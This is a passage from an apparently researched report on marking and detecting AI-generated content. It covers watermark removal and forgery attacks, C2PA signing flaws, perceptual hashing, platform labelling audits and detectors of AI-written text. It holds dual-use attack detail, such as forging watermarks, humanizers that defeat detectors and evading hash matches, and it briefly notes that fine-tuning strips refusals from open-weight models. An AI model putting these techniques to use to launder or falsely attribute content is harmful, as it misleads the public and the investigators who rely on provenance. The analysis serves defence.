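
The factor of √2 arises because an attacker might work out which directions belong to each half, but not how the values are arranged within it. Noise of total size ε spread over *d* directions has a typical size of ε/√*d* in each. If the attacker concentrates the same noise in half of them, the typical size rises to ε/√(*d*/2), which is √2 times larger. Lee and Chang show that no better proof could reduce this factor.

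In tests, white noise of size 30, just under a quarter of the size of the original noise, removed a 512-bit message from 17% of images. The attack that exploits small values succeeded on 19%, so it had lost almost all its advantage over white noise.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The games don't cover the most natural use of a public detector, which is to keep testing an image while trying to remove its watermark. In REM2, the attacker must make all queries before receiving the image to attack.

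Lee and Chang also leave adaptive queries, where each query depends on earlier answers, to future work. They outline how an attacker could use such queries to learn the one-time rotation of a single image and then work towards the long-term one. Stopping this would probably require a scheme with no long-term rotation, but nobody has shown how the detector would then recover the one-time rotation reliably.

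The guarantee is based on how much the starting noise changes, which can be a poor guide to how much the picture visibly changes. Goonatilake and Ateniese cite work showing that cropping and resizing can erase a pseudorandom-code watermark while leaving the picture visually close to the original. The proof also doesn't cover attacks on the step that estimates the noise from a finished image, or attackers who accept a picture with a different meaning, as the impossibility theorem allows.

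Goonatilake and Ateniese report that recent cryptanalysis can distinguish the practical version of the underlying code from random bits in about 2²² (four million) operations, which a laptop can easily perform. Lee and Chang used an existing implementation of such a code in their experiments. Their theorem still holds if the code is secure, but current software may not provide a secure one.

### Public detectors and secret boundaries

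European law now pushes providers to offer public detectors, whose answers gradually reveal a boundary that many watermarks need to keep secret.

Rate limits would be effective against Lee and Chang's attack, which used 268 million queries, as long as the detector stays on the company's servers. Their experiment processed about 650 queries per second on each GPU, although generating one image takes about 2.5 seconds, so it must have given the detector noise values directly. An attacker using a public website would have to upload finished images, and generating 268 million of them would take about 21 years on one GPU. Google reports a million checks a day for its own detector, and at that rate the queries would equal almost nine months of traffic from all its users. This attack doesn't apply to Google's SynthID, however, because Google marks finished images.

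That condition may not last. Lee and Chang point to a popular open-source program that approximates the SynthID detector. If an approximation is good enough, an attacker can query it without limit and without appearing in the provider's logs.

Providers can also limit what their detectors reveal in each answer. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (2025) notes that Google's deployed detectors gave only a yes-or-no result, while the open-source version of SynthID-Text exposes the detection score. Hiding scores slows attackers, but it also prevents a journalist who has to decide whether to publish from seeing how strong the evidence is.

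A provider could embed two marks with separate keys, one for a public detector and the other for investigators. An attacker could erase the public mark without knowing whether the private one survived. The second mark would add cost and could affect quality, and the investigators' detector would become a target for theft.

### Forgery

Removing a watermark leaves a file unmarked, like most files online, so checking it for a watermark is inconclusive. Forging a watermark creates false evidence, which can make a genuine recording look AI-generated or make it seem that a company's tools produced something they didn't. A few well-publicised forgeries could also lead people to doubt every positive result, so forgery may do more harm than removal even if it is much rarer.

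A low false positive rate does not protect against forgery, because it measures how often a detector flags unmarked content by accident. A detector might wrongly flag only one in a million ordinary photographs and still flag every photograph to which a forger has added the watermark.

A watermark's robustness to editing can help a forger. If a text watermark survives small edits, someone can take a marked answer, insert a "not", and attribute the opposite claim to the provider's model. An image watermark that survives partial edits has the same problem.

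For text, *DITTO* (2025) describes a forger who trains a model on watermarked output from someone else's model. The new model learns the watermark along with the writing style and can produce new text that carries the watermark. The attack worked against a green-list scheme and SynthID-Text, and the forger could strengthen the watermark without a clear loss of quality.

*Towards Robust Content Watermarking Against Removal and Forgery Attacks* (Zhu, Wang and Gao, 2026) tested a published attack on several image watermarks added during generation. With a single marked image, the attack could forge the mark so well that the detector treated the forgeries as genuine, separating them from ordinary unmarked images almost perfectly (an AUC of nearly 1).

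One proposed defence varies where the mark goes and the step at which the model adds it, depending on what the picture shows. A mark copied from a picture of a cat is then likely to be in the wrong place for a picture of a street. The defence also checks for scores that are unusual in either direction, because a common removal attack overshoots and leaves the opposite of the original pattern. In its designers' tests, it outperformed earlier schemes against three removal attacks and three forgery attacks.

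This is promising but weak evidence of security, because Zhu and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know how the watermark works. An attacker who knew could choose a marked example with similar content, or avoid overshooting. The scheme also has to generate each picture twice, because it needs an unmarked version to choose the settings.

### Traces of removal

Even successful removal may leave detectable traces in an image. Goonatilake and Ateniese trained a separate forensic detector on the output of each of six removal attacks. At a target false positive rate of 1%, each detector caught at least 99% of the altered images. In a joint test of five attacks, only one of 750 images lost its watermark, stayed close to the original and escaped the forensic detector.

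UnMarker, an attack that works on the image alone, removed the watermark from all 150 pictures and kept each one close to the original. However, the forensic detector flagged all of them.

These detectors were trained on many examples of the attack they were tested on, so they may miss a new one. Compression also weakens them. At a false positive rate of 0.1%, detection of UnMarker fell from 98% to 28% after JPEG compression at quality 85. This is a serious limitation for platforms, which need very low false positive rates and often compress uploads. Ordinary AI editing can leave similar traces, so a positive result justifies a closer look but doesn't prove an attempt to deceive.

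Attackers can also adapt: in one test, altering the images again fooled a fixed detector 99.97% of the time, although a newly trained detector then separated them perfectly. Goonatilake and Ateniese also prove that, in an idealised model, an attacker could leave no trace by replacing fine detail with detail that exactly matches the statistics of clean images. Nobody knows how to do this for real watermarks, so defenders currently have an advantage, but it may not last.

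The attacks in this section vary greatly in what they require:

| Attack | Access | Main cost | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk on text (Harel-Canada and colleagues) | The marked text, an editing model and a quality judge | Up to 1,000 edits | 26% removed, about 10% after human review |
| Random walk on images (Goonatilake and Ateniese) | The marked image and an open-weight model | 50 rounds of edits | 150 of 150 removed, 64 of them close to the original |
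| UnMarker (Goonatilake and Ateniese) | The marked image | Repeated optimisation of each image | 150 of 150 removed, all with detectable traces |
| Extra tournament (Omidi and colleagues) | Queries to the text model | 32 samples per token | 0–5% still detected, by the averaging score only |
| Reconstructing a secret rotation (Lee and Chang) | A detector and marked images | About 268 million queries, once | Secret largely recovered |
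| Image forgery (Zhu and colleagues) | One marked image and a substitute model | Optimisation of each image | Detector accepts nearly all forgeries |

### Marks for open-weight models

Anyone who runs an open-weight model controls the software that picks its words, so they can leave out a text watermark. Image models often have the same weakness. *When AI Eats Itself* (2024) notes that Stable Diffusion's invisible watermark was a feature of the reference script for generating images, so other programs can leave it out.

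Developers can instead build the watermark into a model's weights. Stable Signature does this by fine-tuning the part of an image model that produces the final pixels, so users can't simply switch the watermark off. Zhang and colleagues still weakened it in finished images with their random-walk attack, which raised the average *p*-value from about 0.000006 to 0.06. Lee and Chang also cite an attack that removes it from the model itself.

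Language models trained on watermarked text can learn to reproduce the watermark. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) trained models on text marked with SynthID-Text, then tested 20,000 tokens of their output for the watermark and detected it with a *p*-value of about 10⁻⁶³. After countermeasures, the *p*-value ranged from 0.0001 to 0.18, and 0.18 is too high to be evidence of a watermark.

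An older method trains a model to produce a mark in response to certain inputs. *AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that this works only for those inputs, and that changing the marks requires retraining the model. The marks may help a developer prove that somebody copied the model, but they don't label its everyday output.

If a model can learn a watermark from examples, a developer can build the watermark into open weights, but a forger can teach it to another model in the same way. Fine-tuning could also remove a built-in watermark, since it already removes refusals from open-weight models. A useful test would measure how much retraining the watermark survives and how many examples a forger needs to copy it.

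### Proven resistance with a public detector

The result that providers need is a limit on both attacks that holds while the detector is open to the public. For an attacker who knows the whole design and can make *Q* adaptive queries, including queries about the target file, it would state:

P(removal with a change people find acceptable) ≤ ε₁ and P(forgery) ≤ ε₂.

A provider might aim for *Q* = 1 million, ε₁ = 5% and ε₂ = one in a million. *Q* should reflect how many accounts an attacker could realistically open under the provider's rate limits. Human judgements should define "acceptable", and the definition should cover crops and regenerated images, not just small changes in the noise. The proof would also need a code that survives cryptanalysis, and outsiders should attack the finished software.

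Lee and Chang have come closest for removal, but their games include neither adaptive queries nor forgery. The impossibility theorem suggests that no proof will cover an attacker who can freely change the content, so the realistic aim against that attacker is to make removal difficult. Once removing a mark takes more effort than making similar content with an unmarked open-weight model, attackers will switch models, and making removal harder will add little protection. Forgers can't do this because an unmarked model can't give them a particular company's watermark, so resistance to forgery stays valuable however good open-weight models become.

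## Signed metadata, fingerprints and visible labels

Signed metadata is much easier to lose than a watermark, but it protects better against forgery. A forger can copy a watermark from one picture to another, whereas a digital signature fails its check if someone moves it to a different file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, which Microsoft co-founded, develops the C2PA standard and calls its signed records Content Credentials.

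### How a camera signs a photograph

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, gives the example of a camera that signs its own pictures:

1. The camera writes statements about the picture, called assertions. They cover details such as the camera itself and include a thumbnail.
2. It computes a cryptographic hash of the image, a short code that changes unpredictably if even one pixel changes.
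3. It lists the assertions and the hash in a claim, and signs the claim with a private key.
4. It embeds the assertions, claim and signature in the image file. This package is called a manifest.
5. A viewer's software checks the signature, the certificate behind it and the hash. The certificate is a document in which a recognised authority vouches for the owner of the key.

If *x* is the image, H the hash function and *c* the claim, which contains H(*x*), the camera computes

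σ = Sign(private key, *c*).

The software accepts a file *x*′ only if Verify(public key, *c*, σ) succeeds and H(*x*′) = H(*x*). Anyone can run this check, because the public key can be published without helping anyone work out the private one.

C2PA's *Content Credentials Deployment Guidance* (2026) describes three possible results when software checks a file for credentials. "Trusted" means the record is intact and the signer is on C2PA's trust list. "Valid" means the record is intact, but the signer may not be on the list. Anyone can create their own certificate, so "valid" alone is weak evidence of who signed. The third result is that the software finds no credentials.

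Suppose a photographer uses such a camera at a protest. The same picture can then produce very different results:

| What happens to the picture | What the file carries | What a check finds |
|---|---|---|
| The camera saves it | The camera's manifest | Trusted |
| The photographer crops it in software that supports C2PA | The camera's manifest and a new one with the edit, a new hash and the software's signature | Trusted, with the edit in its history |
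| Someone edits it in software that leaves the old manifest in place | The camera's manifest, with a hash of the old pixels | Invalid |
| Someone takes a screenshot | A new image with no manifest | No credentials |
| A platform strips the metadata | The picture without its manifest | No credentials |

An AI-made fake that never had a record would get the same result as the screenshot, so a missing credential is no evidence that a picture is fake. C2PA still advises people to treat content without credentials cautiously.

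### What a valid signature proves

According to *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026), a valid signature certifies that the metadata came from a particular key and that nobody has changed it since signing. It doesn't certify that the metadata's claims are true. For example, a camera can validly sign a photograph of a screen showing an AI-made picture. Similarly, Anthropic attaches credentials to image files that Claude creates, but warns that Claude may only have converted somebody else's work.

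A signature can also support a false record, as the Nikon Z6 III showed. Nikon added C2PA signing to the camera in August 2025. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack used a flaw in its multiple-exposure mode to make it sign an AI-generated picture of a pug flying an aeroplane. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) reports that Nikon suspended the service and revoked every certificate it had issued. But cameras that already had a certificate could keep signing until their owners next connected them to Nikon's servers. Checking tools also continued to accept the pictures, because by default they didn't look up whether a certificate had been revoked. When Horshack switched that check on, his images failed.

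The problems extended beyond one manufacturer. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) analysed version 2.2 of the standard and found that officially conforming checkers accepted certificates known to be compromised. Different checkers also gave inconsistent results for the same material. The standard lets a signer exclude part of a file from the hash, and an attacker could change that part without detection.

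The Content Authenticity Initiative explains that an independent service can stamp a signature with the time, which lets a checker confirm that the certificate was valid then, even if it has since expired or been revoked. Golaszewski and colleagues also showed that an attacker could alter the timestamp. Even a correct timestamp wouldn't have helped with the Nikon pictures, because those certificates were unreliable from the day the cameras received them.

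C2PA describes its conformance programme as an independent signal that a product meets a minimum security standard. By May 2026, 54 products from 31 companies had passed. Golaszewski and colleagues, who examined an early version of the programme, object that it certified products without technical review. C2PA adopted some of their proposed fixes in version 2.3 of its standard, which is now at version 2.4. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-48437* (2026), an August entry in a Spanish vulnerability database, records a new medium-severity flaw in how Content Credentials software validated certificates.

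The security of a signature also depends on where the key is kept. In the Microsoft study *Media Integrity and Authentication*, Young, Vaughan and colleagues (2026) consider signing in a data centre the safest option. Phones can detect some tampering with their software, but the owner of an ordinary PC can alter almost any program on it, including one that writes manifests. Since version 2.3, certificates can record how secure the signing device is, but this will help viewers only if platforms show it clearly.

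### How a watermark can recover a lost record

A provider can keep a copy of each manifest in a database and put a reference number in the image as a watermark. If the file loses its metadata, a checker reads the number from the pixels and retrieves the manifest. A fingerprint can serve the same purpose without changing the image. The checker computes the fingerprint again and looks for the closest match in the database. C2PA uses the term "durable credential" for a manifest that can be recovered this way.

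Young and colleagues examined 60 combinations of results from manifests, watermarks and fingerprints. Only 20 justified high confidence. In all 20, either the file still has a valid manifest with a matching hash, or its watermark leads to a stored manifest whose hash matches the file.

Requiring a matching hash is a severe restriction. If a platform removes the metadata but leaves the image data alone, the watermark can restore full confidence. A screenshot or a recompressed upload has different data, so its hash no longer matches. The watermark may still lead to the right record, but the checker can't rule out that someone changed the picture. Young and colleagues recommend giving such results only to forensic investigators, not to the general public. That is too cautious, because it would withhold results for the most common ways of sharing a picture. A checker could instead show the stored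 thumbnail beside the uploaded copy and explain that the two may differ. People could then spot a replaced face or a missing person.

A recovered record can also be the wrong one. If an attacker forges a watermark or finds a fingerprint collision, a fake can be matched to a genuine photograph's record. Young and colleagues suggest checking the watermark against a fingerprint, so that an attacker would have to defeat both.

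### How perceptual hashing works

A cryptographic hash is useless for finding altered copies because any small change produces a new code. Perceptual hashing is designed to give similar pictures similar codes. One simple method divides a picture into squares, averages the brightness of each and writes 1 for squares brighter than the overall average and 0 for the rest. With eight squares and invented brightness values, it works like this:

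| Picture | Brightness of each square | Average | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200, 180, 60, 40, 190, 170, 90, 30 | 120 | 11001100 |
| Brightened and compressed copy | 214, 196, 77, 52, 206, 183, 104, 48 | 135 | 11001100 |
| Different picture | 150, 70, 160, 50, 80, 170, 140, 60 | 110 | 10100110 |

The copy has the same code as the original, although every brightness value has changed. The other picture's code differs from the original's in four of the eight positions. Software usually reports a match if the number of differences is below a threshold.

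Real systems need much longer codes. If codes were random strings of 64 bits, two unrelated pictures would differ in ten or fewer positions about once in 100 million comparisons. If a platform compared each upload with a million stored codes, an innocent upload would have about a 1% chance of a false match. Real pictures are less varied than random strings, which makes false matches more likely.

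The best-known use of fingerprints is matching uploads against known child sexual abuse imagery. Systems such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA let platforms do this without keeping a collection of illegal material.

An attacker can try to evade a match by making small changes to a picture that alter its code, or by changing a harmless picture so that its code matches a banned one's. Longer codes make these attacks harder but need more storage and computation. Someone with access to the database could also add innocent material to it. Young and colleagues recommend human review of possible matches, which is particularly important when a false match could lead to an accusation of child abuse.

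To use fingerprints for AI-generated content, a provider would have to record one for everything its users make. This would reduce users' privacy even if the provider deleted the content. Anyone with access to the database and a copy of a picture could find out whether the service made it and, if the entry includes an account number, who requested it. A court, a hacker or a government looking for the author of a satirical cartoon could use the database this way. Human review would reduce privacy further, because the provider would have to keep a thumbnail of each picture for the reviewer to compare.

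Providers can make a leak of their fingerprint records less damaging by leaving out account numbers and deleting entries after a fixed time. But a picture may first cause trouble years after someone made it, when the provider has already deleted the entry that could have identified its origin.

### What platforms keep and show

The record helps viewers only if platforms keep it and display the result. In 2025 *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI-generated video to eight platforms, and only YouTube added a warning, according to the AI Incident Database. Viewers had to open the video's description to see the warning.

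The media outlet Indicator has run two larger tests on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. In the first, in October 2025, the five platforms labelled 169 of 516 posts. The second, reported in *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of them, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%, and was the only platform that had not improved since the first test.

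These tests should have been easy to pass, because they used well-known generators and made no attempt to deceive. The generator was sometimes at fault. Meta, which sits on C2PA's steering committee, did not seem to attach credentials to the images and videos from its own AI site. *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly* describes one user's test, in which Sora videos carried C2PA data only when downloaded without the visible watermark. OpenAI had said that all Sora videos carried the data. The device used for uploading also affected whether a label appeared. An Adobe executive told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

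Fstoppers' *What Is Truth in a Post-Photography World?* (2026) reports that, as of April, Instagram and X users also saw no verifiable record on genuine photographs, even those the photographer had signed in the camera.

California's AI Transparency Act, as it stood in January 2026, requires large platforms to detect and display provenance data from January 2027, and to keep it where technically feasible. Young and colleagues warn that the wording could also cover older, unsigned metadata, which anyone can edit. A platform might then show a false date beside a real photograph as prominently as it shows a signed record.

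Visible marks in the content itself don't depend on platforms, but they are easy to remove or fake. NewsGuard's *OpenAI’s Sora* found that a free online tool removed the visible watermark from a video in about four minutes. Anyone can also paste the Content Credentials icon onto a picture that has none.

### What labels do to belief

*People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated, even if true or human-made* (Altay and Gilardi, 2024) reports two experiments with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled "AI-generated" as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or AI had written them. The effect was a third as large as that of a "false" label. Participants tended to assume the label meant that AI had written the headline without human supervision.

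This is a drawback, because a label about how something was made also reduced belief in true information. A more precise label, such as "AI improved the wording", might avoid some of that loss of belief. The experiments placed the labels next to the headlines, so they measured how people respond to a label they see, not how often they notice one in a busy feed. A disclosure inside a video description would presumably have much less effect.

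Labels may also make unlabelled content seem more credible. Pennycook, Bear and colleagues (2020) called this the "implied truth effect" in a study of fact-checking warnings. In an experiment with 1,568 people, participants who saw no warnings considered sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When some false headlines carried a warning, participants considered sharing 16.1% of those but 36.2% of the false headlines without one.

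The study concerned false news, so the size of the effect may differ for AI labels. The same reasoning applies, though, and low labelling rates make the problem worse. If 30 of every 100 pictures in a feed are AI-made and the platform labels 14% of them, as Instagram did in the audit, about 27% of the unlabelled pictures are AI-made. A viewer who overestimates the platform and believes it catches 90% would expect only about 4%, and would therefore place too much confidence in unlabelled pictures.

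Ziv (2026) argues in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire* that such tools may leave people worse off by giving them false confidence in content marked as genuine. The Nikon case shows how this could happen.

A common argument for marks is that they can reduce harm even if they stop only unsophisticated attackers, as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes notes. Pennycook and colleagues also found a remedy, which was to label some true headlines "true" as well. People could then tell that an unlabelled headline was unchecked, and participants considered sharing only 26.9% of the unlabelled false headlines, slightly fewer than with no labels at all.

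For pictures, the equivalent is to display the credentials of signed photographs as well as labels on AI-made ones. This is a good answer to false credibility, but Young and colleagues expect people to become more sceptical of pictures without a record as records become common. A witness who films police violence on a cheap phone could then find that nobody believes the video.

### Calling real evidence fake

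Guilty people can exploit that scepticism by falsely dismissing scandals as misinformation. *The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) tested this tactic in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. It raised support for politicians when participants had read about the scandal, but was largely ineffective against video. The research predates the convincing video generators of the past two years, so such denials may now work better against video.

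Marks and detectors can make it more persuasive to deny that authentic material is real. An attacker can make a trivial AI edit to a real photograph so that a checker reports it as "AI-generated or modified". Young and colleagues recommend showing both a thumbnail of the original and the edited area. They also describe an attacker who generates a close imitation of a real photograph, then uses a detector's correct result on the imitation to dispute the original. They cite reporting from Iran in January 2026 in which people used AI-checking results to dismiss authentic material.

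They consider a digital signature on the original file the only trustworthy protection against such claims. A signature with a reliable early timestamp can show that the photograph existed before the imitation. But the cameras that support signing are mostly expensive, so professional photographers are much more likely to have this protection than bystanders.

### A record that protects its author

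Signing can put those same bystanders at risk. The photographer and software developer Tim Bray examined the record of a picture he had cropped and adjusted in Adobe's Lightroom. It contained his edits and his camera's serial number (Bray (2025), in *C2PA Investigations*). A serial number could link an anonymous photograph of a protest to holiday pictures the same person posted under their own name. Removing the number from the assertions doesn't prevent this if the pictures all carry the same certificate.

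Microsoft Research's *Provenance for Trustworthy Digital Media* describes ways to protect signers' privacy, from pseudonyms to stronger anonymity, and Microsoft Research has released an open-source prototype. In principle, a camera could prove that it holds a certificate from a recognised manufacturer without revealing which one. Google's Pixel 10 phones use a simpler method, signing each picture with a new key so that no two pictures share a certificate.

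Anonymity makes it harder to respond to a stolen key. Nikon could revoke its certificates because it knew which ones it had issued. If nobody can link a signature to a device, it isn't enough for a manufacturer to publish the number of a compromised camera. Each camera would also have to prove, without identifying itself, that it isn't on a list of revoked devices.

A convincing test would send signed photographs through the largest platforms, then crop them and take screenshots. A reasonable target is for independent checkers to recover the right record at least 95% of the time and a wrong one no more than once in a million lookups. They should also reject a compromised device within a day of its revocation. To test privacy, researchers would give an attacker two signed pictures and ask whether they came from the same camera. The system would pass if

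P(correct answer) ≤ ½ + ε,

where half the pairs share a camera and ε is very small. The attacker should have access to the database of stored records, because a leak there could undo the anonymity of the signature. The lookup needs protection too, since a server that receives every picture people check would learn who is investigating what.

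## Detecting AI-written text that carries no mark

If a text never had a watermark, or has lost it, a detector can examine only the words. Some detectors measure how predictable the words are to a language model. Others are classifiers trained on large collections of human and AI texts. The best classifiers now make very few mistakes on text written entirely by a human or entirely by AI, but they do much worse once somebody has rewritten the text or mixed human and AI writing.

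### Measuring predictability

Language models tend to generate likely words, so other language models usually assign high probability to their text too. The standard measure is log-perplexity, which is lower for more predictable text. It is the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p* is the probability a model gives each word given the words before it.

The measure breaks down when the prompt is odd. Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024), in *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, give the example of a GPT-4 paragraph about a capybara who is an astrophysicist. Its log-perplexity was well above the average for human writing, so a detector that didn't know the prompt would take it for human. Their detector, Binoculars, corrects for this by dividing by the surprise one would expect at each point in the text:

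*B* = [−(1/*L*) Σᵢ ln *q*ᵢ(*x*ᵢ)] / [−(1/*L*) Σᵢ Σᵥ *r*ᵢ(*v*) ln *q*ᵢ(*v*)]

Here *x*ᵢ is the token at position *i* in a text of *L* tokens, and *q*ᵢ gives the scoring model's probabilities at that position. A second, closely related model gives the probabilities *r*ᵢ, and the inner sum runs over every token *v* that could come next. The numerator measures how surprising the actual words are, and the denominator measures how surprising the second model's choices would be on average. People's choices tend to be more surprising than another model's, so a low *B* suggests that AI wrote the text.

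Take the sentence "The dog chased the ball" and score its last three words, with invented figures:

| Word | Probability *q* | −ln *q* | Expected surprise |
|---|---|---|---|
| chased | 0.05 | 3.00 | 2.4 |
| the | 0.60 | 0.51 | 1.2 |
| ball | 0.30 | 1.20 | 1.9 |
| Average | | 1.57 | 1.83 |

*B* is 1.57/1.83, or 0.86, which is below the Binoculars threshold of 0.901, so the text counts as AI. If the dog had chased the moon, and "moon" had a probability of 1%, the top line would rise to 2.70. The expected surprise would stay at 1.83 because it depends only on the earlier words, so *B* would rise to about 1.5, which counts as human. Three words are far too few for a real verdict. The capybara paragraph scored 0.73, so Binoculars correctly classified it as AI.

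*SPADE* (2026) describes two other scores that use related signals. Fast-DetectGPT relies on AI text lying near a local peak of probability, and NTS compares a text's scores at high and low temperature.

People also write predictable prose, which limits every score based on predictability. Emi and Spero (2024), in *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, point out that perplexity-based methods misclassify human documents in a model's training data, such as the Declaration of Independence. A provider could test a text against its own model's predictions, but Goedecke (2026), in *Text AI watermarks will always be trivial to remove*, argues that this would produce too many false positives, because a person is much more likely to write like Claude by accident than to reproduce a keyed watermark.

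### Training on the hardest examples

For their commercial detector, Pangram, Emi and Spero instead train a neural network on pairs of texts. For each human document, a language model writes a "mirror" on the same topic and of about the same length. For a four-star restaurant review, the model writes another four-star review of the same restaurant. Without this matching, the classifier might learn to tell human and AI texts apart by their length or topic.

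More pairs stopped helping after about 40,000 examples per type of text, because most were too easy to teach the network anything. Accuracy stayed below 98%, however many random examples the team added. They therefore searched for difficult ones:

1. Train a first classifier on about 360,000 examples.
2. Run it on a pool of millions of human documents and collect those it wrongly flags.
3. Generate an AI mirror of each one.
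4. Add both to the training set, retrain, and repeat until the classifier stops improving.

Each training round concentrates on human writing that the classifier mistakes for AI writing, together with AI writing on the same subject, so the classifier has to learn a finer distinction than the one that misled it. The false positive rate fell from 2.29% to 0.02% on documents kept out of training, and from 5.34% to 0.05% on encyclopaedia articles.

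These figures come from a vendor, but the approach has spread. GPTZero, another commercial detector, originally used perplexity and its variation across a text. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) describes the current version as a neural classifier trained on human and AI text.

Such classifiers may learn to recognize something narrower than machine writing in general. Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors*, tested GPTZero and Pangram on text from base models, which are trained to continue text but not to act as assistants. Both detectors classified most of it as human, but not the text from assistant versions of the same models. They therefore seem to detect traces of the assistant training. That works for text from popular chatbots, but it's a weak basis for a claim about all AI writing.

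### Independent tests

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, tested detectors on 1,992 human passages written before 2020 and matching passages from each of four models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4. The texts ranged from product reviews of about 80 words to novel excerpts of nearly 1,000. In 2026 the research group Epoch AI ran a smaller test with the newer models Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It used 495 passages of about 500 words, written before ChatGPT's release by 99 writers of blogs, fiction and scientific papers. For each writer, each model imitated the writer's style on a subject the model chose, then wrote a second passage on the same subject from a basic prompt.

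| Test | Measure | Pangram | GPTZero | Originality.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jabarian and Imas, threshold 0.5 | False positive rate | 0% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| | True positive rate, by model | 97.3–98.7% | 97.1–99.8% | 62.7–97.3% |
| Epoch AI, default settings | False positive rate | 0% | 0% | 4% |
| | True positive rate, basic prompt | 100% | 99% | 99.7% |
| | True positive rate, imitated style | 90% | 89% | 82% |

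*Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) also ranked Pangram and GPTZero highest of seven detectors. Neither made an error on 200 human texts in *Synthetic Sources?* (2026). By contrast, the older open-source classifier that Jabarian and Imas tested flagged 95% of human passages as AI-written at the same threshold.

With no errors in 1,992 passages, the true error rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, and with none in 495 it could be as high as 0.6% (at 95% confidence). Jabarian and Imas took their human texts from public collections, including Amazon and Yelp reviews and Project Gutenberg novels. Pangram's developers have used the same sources, so some of the passages may have been in the detector's training data.

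Short texts are harder to classify. On passages of fewer than 50 words, false positive rates reached 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, both on restaurant reviews. Accuracy also depends on subject matter. When models imitated a particular scientist, each of the three detectors missed about a quarter of the passages or slightly more. Pangram missed 16 of 33 scientific passages by Gemini.

Tests on text rewritten to avoid detection have produced conflicting results. Jabarian and Imas put every AI passage through a commercial "humanizer", a tool sold for this purpose. Pangram still caught nearly all the longer passages, while GPTZero missed about half or more in most categories. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) used a different humanizer on AI versions of published abstracts, and both detectors caught fewer than 4%. The studies also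 used different types of text and versions of Pangram, so the choice of humanizer may not explain the whole gap. Karr and colleagues also didn't check whether the rewritten abstracts kept their scientific meaning. Still, a detector's success against one humanizer is poor evidence that it will succeed against another, and a student can buy access to such a tool without knowing how any detector works.

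Ordinary rewriting can have a similar but smaller effect. *ARB* (2026) cites a test in which translating, summarising or paraphrasing ChatGPT's answers reduced trained classifiers' accuracy by 12 to 13 percentage points.

### Experienced readers

People who often use chatbots for writing can match the best software at detecting AI-written text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust*, paid readers to judge 300 English articles, half of them AI-written. In the first batch, four people with little experience of using AI to write labelled 57% of the AI articles and 52% of the human ones as AI-written. This was barely better than guessing, though they were confident in their answers.

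Five experienced readers judged all 300 articles. By majority vote, they mistook one AI article for human writing and classified the rest correctly, even though some of the AI articles had been paraphrased or humanized.

| Detector | True positive rate, all AI articles | False positive rate | True positive rate, humanized articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of five experienced readers | 99.3% | 0% | 100% |
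| Pangram | 98.0% | 2.0% | 90.0% |
| GPTZero | 85.3% | 0.7% | 46.7% |
| Binoculars, accuracy setting | 66.7% | 1.3% | 6.7% |

The readers noticed favourite AI words such as "crucial" and "testament", formulaic structures and vaguely optimistic endings. They could also explain their decisions, whereas a detector that outputs a score can't. Their combined vote was much more reliable than individual readers' judgments. One reader caught none of the humanized articles, and another wrongly flagged 12% of the human-written ones. Each article cost $10 to check, at $2 for each of the five readers, which is reasonable for a disputed thesis but not for a million product reviews. Russell and colleagues chose the first reader because of an excellent score and recruited four more with similar backgrounds, so an average heavy user of chatbots may do worse. The AI-written articles came from models that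 are now about two years old.

### Whether better models must become undetectable

In *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023) proved that the total variation distance (TV) between human and AI writing limits how well any detector can perform. TV is half the sum, over all possible texts, of the absolute difference between the probability that a human source produces the text and the probability that an AI source does. It is 0 if the two sources produce every text with the same probability and 1 if no text could come from both.

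A detector's true positive rate can't exceed its false positive rate by more than TV. If TV is 0.2, a detector that wrongly flags 1% of human texts can catch at most 21% of AI texts. Applying this limit at every threshold also limits the AUROC, the chance that a random AI text scores higher than a random human one:

AUROC ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

With a TV of 0.2, this gives 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, where random guessing would score 0.5. For a detector to catch 90% of AI texts at a false positive rate of 1%, the TV must be at least 0.89.

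The theorem is sound, but the pessimistic conclusion also depends on TV shrinking as models improve. Sadasivan and colleagues supported this assumption with a toy language and with estimates for GPT-2 models of increasing size. They acknowledged that TV is hard to measure for real text.

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, replied that a small distance for one sample becomes a large one for many. Suppose a certain turn of phrase appears in 60% of AI sentences and 40% of human ones. One sentence tells a detector little, since TV for this clue is only 0.2. If the detector counts the phrase in 50 independent sentences from one source, the AUROC is about 0.98. For *n* independent samples, Chakraborty and colleagues give

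TVₙ = 1 − exp(−*nI* + *o*(*n*)),

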